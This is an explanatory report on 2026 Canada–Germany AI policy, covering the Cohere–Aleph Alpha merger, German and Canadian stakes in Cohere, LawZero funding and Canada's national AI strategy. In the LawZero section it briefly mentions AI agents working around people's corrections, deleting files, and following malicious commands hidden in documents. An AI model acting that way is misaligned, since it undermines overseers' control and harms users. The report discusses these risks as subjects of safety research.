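Carney and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, opened negotiations on a Strategic Partnership Agreement at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 July 2026. The agreement is meant to bring existing cooperation under one framework. The Prime Minister of Canada's website lists the areas as security and defence; supply chains and critical minerals; energy; investment; and AI, technology and space. The agreement is supposed to "direct investment in key strategic industries", but the leaders did not say how much or in which companies.

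Defence was probably the more urgent subject. Canada had decided the day before to join the German-Norwegian submarine programme. Carney, Merz and Støre (2026) announced the decision in *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Carney, Chancellor Friedrich Merz* and promised closer military and industrial cooperation. The planned purchase of up to twelve submarines would be the largest submarine order in the history of the German manufacturer TKMS.

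The leaders asked their foreign ministers to complete the partnership agreement by the end of the year, a deadline also given in the German Federal Government's *Canada-Germany Joint Statement*. On 25 August the German information portal deutschland.de described the partnership as "agreed" in July and due to be formalised by the end of 2026 (Novak, *Stronger together*, 2026). However, Carney and Merz had announced only the start of negotiations in July, so Germany and Canada had a political commitment to a partnership but no finished agreement.

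### Whether the governments arranged the merger

The published documents show that both governments wanted companies like Cohere and Aleph Alpha to grow and work together, but they contain nothing about bringing these two together. The order of events could suggest a link between the agreements and the merger. The ministers called for commercial champions in December 2025, merger talks began around the start of 2026, and by April both ministers were in Berlin to welcome the merger plan. When Reuters asked Cohere about the talks, the company pointed to the Sovereign Technology Alliance. However, governments often include support for business in cooperation agreements, and Canada was also pursuing AI agreements with several other countries.

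Named officials went somewhat further. Joly said in a 15 April interview that Canada needed "to put companies together to do business together" and that it was "reinforcing Cohere" (Smith and Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada needs global partners on AI to counter hyperscalers, says Joly*). She was answering a question about Cohere but talking about trade policy more broadly, and she would not discuss the merger talks. In Berlin, Solomon thanked both countries for their diplomatic efforts in reaching the agreement, according to osna.fm. This is the strongest public hint of a government role, but it is unclear whether diplomats introduced the companies, helped settle disputes or only encouraged them.

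Solomon also told The Logic that the deal was proof from the private sector that the Digital Alliance was more than words. That description gives the governments some credit but leaves the decision with the companies. After Carney and Merz spoke in August, the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published a list of joint achievements that includes the agreement on AI and the Sovereign Technology Alliance but not the merger. If the governments had arranged the merger, it would have been an obvious addition.

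The claims of a more active government role come from unnamed sources. Handelsblatt's sources said that the German digital ministry had advocated for the deal and that Berlin was willing to be a key customer of the merged company. People in government circles called the deal strategically important to Germany. If this is accurate, the prospect of large public contracts could have made the merger more attractive to both companies. The Logic's unnamed source described a smaller role, saying both governments were "kept informed" of the talks. The accounts are compatible if the companies led the negotiations while Berlin lobbied for the merger.

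Even without a government plan, the companies had enough reason to merge. Aleph Alpha needed a stronger partner, and Schwarz could gain a larger customer for its cloud. Cohere needed engineers in Germany who knew the local market, and Pineau said merging with Aleph Alpha was a much faster way to grow there than hiring a team from scratch. Gomez also wanted Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models and European languages.

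Neither government appears to have publicly denied arranging the deal. The German digital and research ministries did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the talks in April. Joly had a legal reason to avoid getting involved. She is responsible for the Investment Canada Act, under which the government reviews significant foreign takeovers of Canadian companies, so she might have had to rule on the deal. Asked about it, she said, "We will follow the process."

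## The signing at ALL IN and the alliance announced the same day

On 16 September 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement based on their April plan at the ALL IN conference, where Canadian and German ministers also announced an AI alliance. Press reports link up to C$300 million to the alliance, all of it for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit safety laboratory. The merger agreement came with promises to keep work in both countries. How Germany could enforce them became clearer only in late November, when its digital ministry confirmed that the state would take a one-euro stake in Cohere that carries special rights.

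### The merger agreement

The companies issued a press release at 10:25 a.m. Montréal time. In it, Cohere (2026) described the two companies as "two established providers of secure, sovereign AI" for governments and highly regulated industries.

On its blog, Cohere called the contract a "definitive business combination agreement". A definitive agreement sets out the final terms and normally obliges both sides to complete the deal once the remaining conditions are met. The main condition here was regulatory approval. A "business combination" can be a merger or an acquisition, so the term leaves open whether Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha.

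Cohere wrote that it had "plans" for headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, which is weaker than an obligation. A company can have headquarters in two cities while its parent is registered in one country, whose law governs the board and shareholders' rights. That country will probably be Canada, given Cohere's promises in April to stay Canadian.

Cohere also plans to keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. This addresses one of the German government's reported concerns from April, when it was pressing for development work to stay in the country. The figure of more than 1,000 employees is less reassuring because it covers both continents, so it would still hold if Cohere cut jobs in Germany and added as many in Canada.

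Two of Aleph Alpha's leaders are to take senior posts when the deal closes. Ilhan Scheer, its co-chief executive and previously the founder of the data analytics company fable+, will become Cohere's chief operating officer and run the company's organisation and expansion worldwide. Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha and its co-chief research officer, will become chief research officer of the combined company, Riehl reported.

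These are influential jobs for people from a company whose owners are to get only about a tenth of the shares. Weinbach's post could matter a lot to Heidelberg, because a research chief helps decide which teams get projects and computing power. But a company can usually replace its executives, so the appointments protect German interests only while Scheer and Weinbach hold the posts.

### The governance safeguards

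In the subheading of the press release, Cohere reaffirmed its commitment to invest in both home countries and offered "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Governance here means the rules for who makes a company's decisions. Such a safeguard could, for example, require a government's consent before the company sells its German business or moves its research abroad.

The most specific public description of the safeguards came ten weeks later, on 26 November, when the German digital ministry confirmed a *Der Spiegel* report that the federal government would buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. Knauth (2026) reports in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* that the finance ministry had approved the purchase. A digital ministry spokesperson said Germany would receive "concrete governance guarantees" securing digital sovereignty. Cohere would commit to helping make Germany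 more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research, development and investment there.

The spokesperson's wording closely matches the September press release, so both probably refer to the same arrangement. If so, the safeguards are at least partly promises to the German state. No German shareholding backed them yet when the companies signed, and in late November the government still said it intended to buy the stake.

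A one-euro stake has practically no voting weight in a company valued at about US$20 billion. Its value lies in the attached rights, which *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) calls "far-reaching". Companies can create a special share, often called a golden share, whose owner may veto certain decisions however small the investment. Germany's stake sounds similar, but the ministry's quoted statement does not mention a veto.

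If Cohere wanted to close the Heidelberg centre, a veto would let Germany block the closure in advance. With only a contractual promise, Germany would have to go to court and show that the closure broke the promise, possibly after the researchers had left. A right to be consulted would let Germany object but not stop the closure.

Becoming a shareholder could also give Germany legal rights it might otherwise lack. The merger agreement is a contract between companies, and outsiders usually cannot enforce a contract unless it gives them rights. A shareholder can rely on the company's own rules and on any agreement it signs when it buys its shares. This may be why the government wants a stake instead of settling for a letter from Cohere.

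The table sets out the main commitments to the two countries and who might enforce them.

| Commitment | When it became public | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in Toronto and Berlin | 16 September, as a plan | Unclear |
| Research centre in Heidelberg | 16 September, as a plan | Possibly Germany, if its guarantee on research covers the site |
| Help in making Germany more competitive in AI | 26 November | Germany in principle, but a breach would be hard to prove |
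| Jobs, research, development and investment in Germany | 26 November | Germany, depending on its special rights |
| Cohere stays Canadian | 29 October | Canada, depending on the terms of its share purchase |

The promise on jobs would be much stronger with a number and a date. If Cohere had to keep 300 jobs in Germany until 2030, for example, officials could check every year whether it had. With a general duty to "secure" jobs, people can disagree about how many must be kept and for how long. They can even disagree about how many jobs to count from, because Aleph Alpha was already planning job cuts before the merger.

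Canada obtained a separate promise as part of the October share purchase reported in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026). The two promises are compatible as long as Cohere grows. If it had to cut costs, Canada and Germany would each want the other to bear the losses, and their special claims on the company could slow a difficult decision.

The safeguards may also fall short of European rules on sovereignty. According to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, the EU's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, and nobody had tested that definition as of October. Germany's one euro would not make Cohere European-owned. Special rights might count towards control, but the power to block a few decisions is usually much less than the power to run a company.

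Using European servers would not change that. Cohere planned to run its software on infrastructure owned by local companies such as Deutsche Telekom or Mistral, according to *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*, a news report from May. Mistral also competes with Cohere and, as a French company, would probably pass an ownership test more easily. It announced the week before ALL IN that it had raised €3 billion at a €21 billion valuation, so German authorities looking for a European supplier would have a well-funded alternative.

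### The alliance between the governments

AFP reported the alliance under a headline saying that Canada and Germany were joining forces for an AI "at the service of the population". It said the two countries aimed to work together on AI at a time of growing concern that the most advanced models could endanger humanity. The report does not mention Cohere, Aleph Alpha or a merger.

Solomon told the conference that no country could do this alone, and that Canada and Germany wanted to create ethical AI in line with their values. He called it a crucial moment in AI's development. Wildberger said the two countries wanted to turn research into trustworthy AI products as part of their commitment to democracy.

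The phrase "at the service of the population" is translated from "a serviço da população", which appears in a Portuguese version of the AFP report that the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas published. AFP attributes the words to Solomon, who presumably spoke English or French to his Montréal audience, so the English phrase is a translation of a translation. He may have said something plainer, such as that AI should serve people. The general meaning is clear enough, but the exact wording is too uncertain to be read as a legal or technical standard.

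AFP linked the announcement to a public debate that had intensified since early summer, after a series of incidents and dire warnings from people in the industry. The day before, Bengio had told the agency that humanity was losing control of AI and called for global safeguards. AFP also described the alliance as part of Canada's broader move towards Europe. Carney was at the European Parliament on the day of the announcement, where European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed that Canada become the EU's first "associate member".

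Canada and Germany already had a Digital Alliance, a declaration on AI and a Sovereign Technology Alliance. The clearest addition in September was the ministers' promise to fund LawZero, which they had named only as a possible partner in February.

### Up to C$300 million for LawZero

LawZero started in June 2025 with a reported US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. Ottawa had promised to support it before ALL IN, but LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking, according to The Logic. The September announcement added Germany and set an upper limit of C$300 million (about US$215 million), roughly seven times LawZero's reported starting funds.

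Neither AFP nor *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) gives each country's share of the sum, so it is unclear how much Germany has committed to the alliance. If Germany paid half, its share would be roughly €94 million, more than twice Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue. But Canada might be paying most of it, since LawZero is based in Montréal and Ottawa had promised support earlier. The final amount could also be smaller, since the sum is given as "up to" a maximum.

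Fortin reported that LawZero would use the money to expand its international scientific team and acquire large-scale compute. Part of the compute will be in Canada, in partnership with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. This fits the unnamed Canadian official's prediction, made after Cohere chose CoreWeave, that later awards would favour Canadian suppliers.

LawZero also plans to open an office in Berlin to extend its work in Europe. The office would give Germany a local benefit from funding a Canadian organisation, though Fortin does not report its planned staff size or its share of the money.

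#### An AI without goals of its own

LawZero calls the system it wants to build Scientist AI. Many current AI systems work as agents, which receive an objective and choose their own steps to reach it. One danger is that an agent pursues its objective in ways its owner did not intend, or works around people whose corrections would get in its way.

Scientist AI would analyse information and give answers based on evidence, without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes it could eventually act as a guardrail for other advanced models. For example, if a company's AI agent proposed deleting thousands of files, Scientist AI might estimate the chance of serious harm before the agent could act, and the company's software would block the deletion if the risk was too high. LawZero also wants to use the technology to make scientific discoveries and better understand the risks of AI.

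A system without goals would still leave some dangers. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a harmful aim and carry out its answers, or write a program to do so. A guardrail also works only if it can judge the actions of a system that may be more capable than it is. These are open research problems, so the C$300 million funds research that may not produce a working safety product.

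### How the two stories became one

The announcements were easy to confuse because they shared a date, a stage and much of their vocabulary. Some news outlets covered them separately. On the Canadian site Digital Journal, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) covered Solomon's speech and the alliance, while *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) covered the merger.

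The word "alliance" caused some of the confusion. In April, Fortune (2026) had described the companies' own deal as a "transatlantic alliance" and presented it as part of a movement among middle powers, countries that want alternatives to American and Chinese AI. In October, Stan's headline used the word for a partnership between Cohere and the consulting firm PwC. The Digital Alliance, the Sovereign Technology Alliance and the September alliance bring the number of arrangements called alliances to five, and Cohere is a party to only two of them.

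The arguments for the merger and the alliance were very similar. Gomez had said in the spring that "each country can't build its own model" and that democracies should work together to build several champions. At ALL IN, Solomon used almost the same reasoning for cooperation between governments. Gomez promised that the merged firm would bring "Canadian-German values" to AI, while Solomon spoke of AI in line with the two countries' values.

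Officials had been linking the merger to their policies for months. In a speech on 7 May, published as the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 44-2* (2026), Wildberger said Germany should build AI as well as use it. He listed his ministry's plans to double data centre capacity by 2030 and quadruple capacity for AI, and its support for European models. He cited Aleph Alpha and Cohere as proof of how powerfully this worked.

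That claim is doubtful. Capacity planned for 2030 can hardly have caused a merger that the companies began negotiating at the start of 2026, and they had their own commercial reasons to merge. Government support for European AI may still have made Germany a more attractive market.

On 16 September the public case for the merger came mainly from the companies. Riehl quotes Gomez and Weinbach on it but no minister, and AFP quotes the ministers only on the alliance. Knauth quotes Wildberger as saying that "a global AI champion" would emerge from the merger, but does not date the remark. Regulators still had to decide on the merger, which would have been a good reason for ministers to say little, though it had not stopped them from speaking in April. In Berlin that month, Solomon had called Cohere "an essential tech company in the world", The Logic reported.

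News reports simplified the connection further. *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’* says that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha "with backing from both governments". This is true in that both ministers had welcomed the deal and promised continued support, but readers could easily take it to mean that both governments were paying for the merger, especially after they announced C$300 million on the day of the signing.

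### A commercial rival or a safe AI for the public

The companies presented the merger as a way to compete with American firms. At ALL IN, Gomez spoke of a Canadian-German champion "at the frontier", meaning among the developers of the most capable models. When someone on stage asked Weinbach whether the combined company could rival OpenAI and Anthropic, he said yes. In April, Schwarz Digits, citing the consulting firm McKinsey, had put the commercial opportunity for sovereign AI at nearly US$600 billion a year, out of a total market of more than US$1 trillion.

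The alliance has a different purpose from sovereign AI, which is about which country and company control a system. LawZero researches whether people can keep control of AI systems at all. A Cohere agent running on a German ministry's own machines might still misunderstand an instruction and delete files, or follow a malicious command hidden in a document.

The two projects could therefore complement each other. Cohere's customers include governments and regulated industries, which have strong reasons to pay for reliable safety checks. If LawZero built a working guardrail, Cohere could offer it with its agents. Solomon seems to see safety and commercial progress as complementary too. He told The Logic that safety research "cannot be an afterthought" and must develop alongside AI's capabilities. Wildberger, who hopes to turn research into trustworthy products, also assumes that safety can help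 sell AI.

The tension appears when safety requires extra money or time. A company trying to catch up with larger rivals has a reason to release powerful agents quickly. If Bengio is right that humanity is losing control of AI, another well-funded competitor at the frontier could make the problem worse, even if it is Canadian-German. Gomez's promise to bring shared values to the technology does not resolve this concern, because developers with good values can still build systems they do not fully understand or control.

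LawZero's success would not necessarily give Cohere an advantage, either. A guardrail would be most useful on the most capable and widely used models, many of which come from the American companies that Cohere wants to challenge. If LawZero shared its work with those companies, the many people in Canada and Germany who use American AI would benefit. Keeping it for Canadian and German firms would help Cohere compete but leave most users without the guardrail.

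The governments would face this choice more directly if LawZero's research supported strict limits on AI agents. Such limits could protect the public but reduce Cohere's sales. In October, Canada committed about five times as much to Cohere's shares as the two countries had promised LawZero. Canada would have to decide on safety rules that could lower the value of its own investment.

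## Canada's ambition to be an AI hub, as argued at ALL IN 2026

Canadian officials want companies to develop, run and export AI from Canada, instead of the country training researchers whose ideas make money elsewhere. At ALL IN, Evan Solomon argued that this requires investment and data centres in Canada, under Canadian rules. Canadian businesses are adopting AI faster than the government assumed in its national strategy of June 2026. Compute is a bigger problem, because the Canadian-controlled projects under negotiation that month would supply about 15% of what the country's companies may need by 2030.

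### Solomon's case in Montréal

Solomon opened the conference on 16 September in front of about 9,000 people. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026 : Ottawa veut bâtir l’IA au Canada*, reports that he built his speech around trust, economic opportunity and sovereignty. He argued for investing at home because Canada would otherwise have to buy computing capacity from someone else, rent other people's innovations and follow their rules.

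He added that by sovereignty he meant the ability to choose where data is kept, which technologies Canada uses and whose infrastructure its researchers and companies depend on, not isolation. On this view, foreign partners are welcome if they share Canada's values.

Building in Canada is a different goal from keeping Canadian control, though. CoreWeave's site in Ontario, for example, is American-run. Canada could become a hub by attracting American data centres and still rent most of its AI from American companies.

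Solomon pointed to a planned public supercomputer as a source of compute under Canadian control. It is to be in Canada and serve researchers and innovators. The government expected to announce the result of the selection process in the autumn. He also mentioned a larger fund to help Canadian companies pay for computing power.

He spent part of the speech on the conditions for private data centres. On 3 September the government had published five principles, which it wrote with help from the Federation of Canadian Municipalities. Under these, projects should bring lasting local benefits, pay their own electricity costs, limit their water use and environmental harm, be open about their effects on communities and have strategic value for Canada. Bell, Cohere, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the principles.

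Solomon promised Canadians that they would not pay more for electricity to finance someone else's innovation. The federal government cannot guarantee this alone, because provinces regulate most electricity prices and local authorities help decide where data centres go. The principles are mainly useful to town councils, which can cite them when a developer asks for land and power.

Hogg reported that Solomon also graded Canada's past year of AI policy at the conference. His grades are weak evidence of how well it went because, as minister, he was assessing his own work. The numbers and dates in the June strategy allow a better check.

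### The strategy of June 2026

Mark Carney launched the strategy, called AI for All, on 4 June. Swensrude's *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (2026) puts its spending at C$2.3 billion. Some of that was not new, as Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes a mix of new and previously announced measures.

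The largest sums in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* are C$700 million for smaller companies' compute, C$500 million for regional programmes that help businesses adopt AI, and C$500 million for a fund that invests in AI companies. Health projects and health data get C$400 million, the national AI institutes get C$130 million to turn research into companies, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million. These items account for nearly all of the C$2.3 billion.

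It is unclear how much new money the Compute Access Fund will get. The fund started with up to C$300 million, and in June the government promised "an additional $700 million", which should bring the total to about C$1 billion. But according to Fortin, Solomon said at ALL IN that the fund had grown to C$700 million, which would mean only C$400 million of new money.

The table compares the main goals with the position at the end of September.

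| Goal | Deadline | Position by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of businesses using AI | 2034 | 19.2% in spring 2026 |
| Up to 250,000 new jobs through AI | 2031 | Too early to measure |
| Up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people | 2031 | Funding announced for 10,000 placements |
| AI courses for 1 million post-secondary students | None | Programme launched on 9 September |
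| A public supercomputer | 2031 | Selection result due in the autumn |
| 850 megawatts of Canadian-controlled compute | 2030 | Partnerships not final in June |

The government also hopes for almost C$200 billion in economic gains, which it equates with a 3% rise in gross domestic product (GDP). Canada's GDP is a little over C$3 trillion a year, so 3% would be about C$100 billion. The C$200 billion presumably covers several years.

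The literacy programme was the quickest result. Friesen (2026) reported in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* that Solomon launched it in Edmonton a week before ALL IN with C$13 million. Its free courses are meant for up to one million students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. That is about C$12 per person, which may be enough for online lessons but not for much personal teaching. In June the government had planned to train only 3,000 educators, so the training planned for the larger group is probably lighter.

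On 25 September, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada announced 10,000 AI-related work placements for young Canadians (*Government of Canada invests in 10,000 AI-related work placements for young Canadians*, 2026). This is a ninth of the 90,000 that the government promised for 2031.

New laws were moving more slowly. Rieger (2026), in *Is Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?*, noted in June that the government had neither introduced nor outlined its promised privacy legislation. Taylor Owen, a member of the task force that advised on the strategy, argued that including substantive protections would have shown Canadians that their rights were a core part of the country's AI ambitions. At ALL IN, Solomon answered such criticism by promising a digital regulator with real enforcement powers.

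### What the government announced at the conference

Most of the federal announcements at ALL IN were commitments still under negotiation or repetitions of the June strategy.

| Purpose | Recipient | Amount | Status in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on safer AI | LawZero | Up to C$300 million, shared with Germany | Promised |
| Open-source AI | Mila, a research institute in Montréal | "Tens of millions" of dollars | Under negotiation |
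| Compute for Canadian companies | Companies that apply | C$700 million | Part of the June strategy |
| Public supercomputer | Operator not yet announced | No new amount | Selection under way |
| Digital regulator | A new public body | No amount | Promised |

Solomon mentioned the Mila money while announcing the institute's collaboration with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. He would not give a final number but called the funding "serious backing". McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* that Mila's president, Valérie Pisano, confirmed the negotiations.

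Anyone can typically download, adapt and use an open-source model for free. A small company or a ministry could run one on its own machines and get much of the control that Cohere sells. Mila's work may therefore make Canadian users less dependent on American suppliers, but also give Cohere a free competitor.

None of these commitments was for Cohere or the merger. On 15 October, Solomon announced a further C$500 million, which MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026) describes as funding for AI investment. The June strategy included regional programmes and an investment fund of C$500 million each, so the announcement may have put existing plans into effect.

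The conference is evidence that Canada can attract the industry's attention. The organisers, ALL IN (2026), counted 10,000 attendees from 50 countries, up from 6,500 a year earlier. More than 40 German companies came, according to McLauchlan's *Canada is leading by example in AI* (2026). Attendance is a poor guide, however, to how many of these companies will invest or hire in Canada.

### Slow adoption by businesses

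An AI hub needs customers as well as laboratories, and Canada has had few customers. At the launch of the strategy, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) acknowledged that the country was among the slowest to adopt AI at scale, with business adoption at just over 12%.

That number was already out of date. A week later, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reported that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in 2024. The survey collected 9,251 responses in April and early May, before the strategy came out, so the strategy cannot have caused the increase.

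Canada would need to gain about five percentage points a year to get from 19.2% to 60% in 2034. It gained seven in the latest year, so the target looks reachable at that pace, but the early users were probably the easiest to persuade. In the same survey, 40.0% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If they don't change their minds, Canada can reach 60% only if nearly all the rest use AI.

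More than 40% of businesses in finance and in information and culture used AI, compared with 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting. Urban businesses were twice as likely as rural ones to use it. Privacy and security concerns were the most common barrier, at 13.4%, followed by cost at 10.6%. Far more businesses saw no use for the technology, which suggests that subsidies alone will not be enough.

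Comparisons with other countries are less reliable. The strategy puts adoption among small and medium-sized businesses at about 8% in Canada, 18% in France and 26% in Germany. But Statistics Canada found 19.9% adoption even among firms with one to four employees. The two Canadian figures must come from different surveys or years, and the gap with Germany could be smaller than the government suggests.

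The government is responding to slow adoption with training, loans and practical help. The federal Business Development Bank has a C$500 million programme to finance AI tools for smaller businesses, and the regional programmes add the same amount. The government calls firms' doubts a "translation problem", meaning that firms have not seen an application that solves a problem they have. This fits the survey, though some firms may be right that AI would not help them much.

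Distrust is a harder obstacle. In an international study that the government cites, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on training and literacy. Industry speakers at ALL IN argued that Canada should use its strength in safe AI to calm these fears, according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*. Protesters demonstrated outside, and one interrupted Solomon's closing panel. He responded that many people had "real concerns about the risks" and that the government had to work with them openly. The regulator that the government has promised will be a better test of that commitment than his response.

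### Companies that leave

The government writes in the strategy that nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters abroad. This figure probably includes companies that Canadians founded in the United States, so it probably overstates the share of companies that leave Canada. But the government concedes that moving to the United States to find customers and capital is easy and "often rational" for a Canadian firm. Rieger similarly argues that foreign companies, mostly American ones, have absorbed much of the industry's private capital, customers and revenue.

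Ottawa is responding with both money and orders. The C$500 million investment fund will give promising AI firms growth capital, sometimes in return for shares. The fund equals about a sixth of the C$3.1 billion in venture capital that Canadian AI companies raised in 2025. It could matter to a few firms, especially as investors have concentrated on a small number of deals.

The government also wants to be a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian technology. This could do more to keep companies in Canada, because a firm with large domestic contracts has less reason to move closer to American buyers. But the government's known civilian contracts with Cohere, the most prominent company the policy is meant to help, total only about C$2.65 million. Ottawa would have to buy far more to influence where a firm of that size grows.

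At ALL IN in 2025, Aidan Gomez joined Solomon for a discussion that was partly about "how to build 10 more Coheres", Soltys reported. A year later, Cohere was still the only Canadian company in the strategy's category of frontier model developers, which makes its decisions unusually important to the plan.

### Foreign chips, clouds and capital

Engineers often measure the size of a data centre by the electricity it can use. The government estimates in the strategy that Canadian companies will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, though it acknowledges that estimates vary. The partnerships it was finalising in June would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then and could eventually grow to 2.3 gigawatts, less than half of the estimated need.

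The government expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of the rest. Under its "build-partner-buy" approach, Canada would build the most important systems at home and work with allies or buy existing products for the others. This is a realistic reply to critics of foreign dependence, but it means giving up the idea that most AI in Canada will soon run under Canadian control.

Foreign factories make almost all of the advanced processors that Canada needs, and the strategy contains no plan to replace them. Owning the processors would still help if the United States restricted chip exports, because a Canadian data centre could keep running those it already had, whereas an American cloud company might have to cut off a customer at once. But the Canadian owner would struggle to expand or replace ageing equipment.

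The Canadian government uses foreign AI when it wants the most capable systems. BetaKit reported that in June the government gained access to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had not released to the general public. Buying some Canadian AI does not end this dependence, and Solomon's definition of sovereignty does not require the government to end it.

Capital is the other constraint. Bell plans to quadruple the capacity of a data centre project in Saskatchewan, bringing its cost to C$50 billion, according to McLauchlan. That is more than 20 times the cost of the entire federal strategy. The data centre would be the largest in Canada, and Bell is a Canadian company, so the project could considerably ease the shortage. But the expansion "rests on a memorandum", according to a Digital Journal headline, and may change before construction.

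George Osborne, a managing director at OpenAI, said at ALL IN that Canada was an "obvious place" for his company to consider a data centre. Gomez said that Canada could become a data centre "superpower" because of its cold climate, land and energy. The climate reduces cooling costs, and more than 83% of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources. Yet the government admits that little power is available for large AI projects today. It plans to double the country's electricity infrastructure by 2050, two decades after companies are expected to need the 5.5 gigawatts.

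### Where the merger fits

In its strategy, the government wants Cohere to "anchor" Canada's foundation models at home and to export them. Foundation models are large general models on which others build applications. The merger clearly helps with exports by giving Cohere a base in Europe's largest economy. A Canadian company that sells mostly to Canadians would have little chance of paying for models that compete with American ones.

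The merger does less for Canada as a location for data centres. A German ministry that buys sovereign AI will want to run it in Germany, perhaps on Schwarz Group's cloud. Cohere would earn the revenue, but the machines, electricity use and much of the support work would be in Germany. As Cohere sells more sovereign AI abroad, it will have to put more of its operations there.

Cohere can train a model in Ontario and then run it on a customer's machines in Berlin. If it spends its German revenue on research and training in Canada, the second headquarters supports Canada's ambition to be an AI hub. If it moves senior researchers and training to Germany, Canada could remain the company's legal home but lose much of the value of being a hub.

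The second headquarters is probably good for Canada as long as Cohere keeps growing. How many researchers it employs in each country and where it trains its largest models will be better signs of success than the location of its head office.

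## Canada's stake of up to C$1.6 billion and the objections to it

On 29 October 2026 Mark Carney committed Canada to buying up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. The government has not announced the size of its stake, but the full sum would buy roughly 4.5% of the company. Canada will pay in stages, and Cohere has promised jobs, compute and a Canadian headquarters in return. The purchase does not seem to depend on the merger with Aleph Alpha. Critics have raised several objections. The most serious is that the terms are secret, so nobody outside the deal can tell how Canada would enforce Cohere's promise to stay.

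### What Cohere promised

Carney announced the commitment at Mila in Montréal, on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* that earlier that day Carney had released Canada's first national security strategy in 20 years. He presented the purchase partly as a security measure, calling it an investment "in choice, in security".

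The Prime Minister of Canada published five conditions:

| Condition | Deadline | How easily Canada could check it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 new, high-paying technical jobs in Canada | 2030 | Easily, once both sides agree on a starting date |
| At least C$1.7 billion committed to additional compute in Canada | 2030 | Fairly easily, but "additional" needs a definition |
| Canadian incorporation and headquarters | None given | Incorporation is a matter of public record, but "headquarters" is a looser term |
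| Research partnerships in Canada and opportunities for students and recent graduates | None given | Hard to check without a minimum |
| Continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None given | Hard to check without a minimum |

Cohere probably had about 700 employees worldwide before the merger, so to meet the jobs target it would have to add more technical staff in Canada than it had employed in total. Aleph Alpha's researchers in Heidelberg would not count toward the target.

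A week later, on 5 November, Cohere published larger numbers. It expects to add more than 1,500 jobs in Canada by 2031, about 1,000 of them technical, and to invest more than C$4 billion in research and AI infrastructure. These are probably mostly the jobs and compute it had promised the government, plus some non-technical jobs and research spending. Cohere counts investment since 2024 toward the C$4 billion, so the total may include its share of the C$725 million compute project that Canada was already helping to fund. Cohere describes these figures as expectations, while the government's conditions are part of an investment agreement.

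The starting date also matters for the jobs. Cohere says its 1,500 jobs result from an effort that began in 2024. If the government's 1,000 jobs are also counted from then, Cohere might have filled some of them before Carney's announcement. The government calls the jobs "new", which suggests a later starting date, but it has not published one.

The second condition requires Cohere to commit C$1.7 billion to compute by 2030, which it could do by signing a contract that year and paying later. The condition restricts where the machines are but not who owns them, so Cohere could meet it with another site like CoreWeave's in Ontario. A Canadian alternative is Bell, which is providing Cohere with computing power under a C$309 million agreement. If that agreement counted as additional, it would cover almost a fifth of the target.

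The last two conditions mostly continue existing work. Cohere already had relationships with Mila and Canada's two other national AI institutes, and it had recently announced partnerships with the University of Toronto and the University of Waterloo. It also plans to create more than 250 paid student positions by 2029. Its work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute dates from the June 2025 memorandum, which BetaKit reported at the time.

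The government calls the purchase a "commercial investment", which implies that it is paying the same price as private investors and expects a return. But private investors do not usually ask a company to hire in a particular country. If hiring in Toronto costs Cohere more than hiring elsewhere, the hiring condition slightly lowers the value of the shares Canada is buying. Calling the purchase commercial may help Canada in trade disputes, because World Trade Organization rules generally do not treat a government's share purchase as a subsidy if it follows the usual practice of private investors.

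### Payment in stages

Canada will pay in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its commitments. The government has not published the number of stages, their dates or what Cohere must do to receive each payment. In such arrangements, the investor typically pays part of the money at the start and the rest as the company reaches agreed milestones, such as hiring a set number of engineers.

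This gives the government some power over Cohere while it still has payments to make to the company. But that power is hardest to use when Cohere is in trouble. If Cohere missed its hiring target because sales had collapsed, withholding the next payment could deepen the crisis and reduce the value of the shares Canada had already bought.

The amount paid so far is not public, but several reports treat the purchase as finished. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reported that Canada had acquired an ownership stake, and *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) said that the government had "cut the cheque". Carney encouraged this reading by telling his audience at Mila that Canada now "has a stake" in the company. The official announcement refers only to a "commitment" and a "planned" investment.

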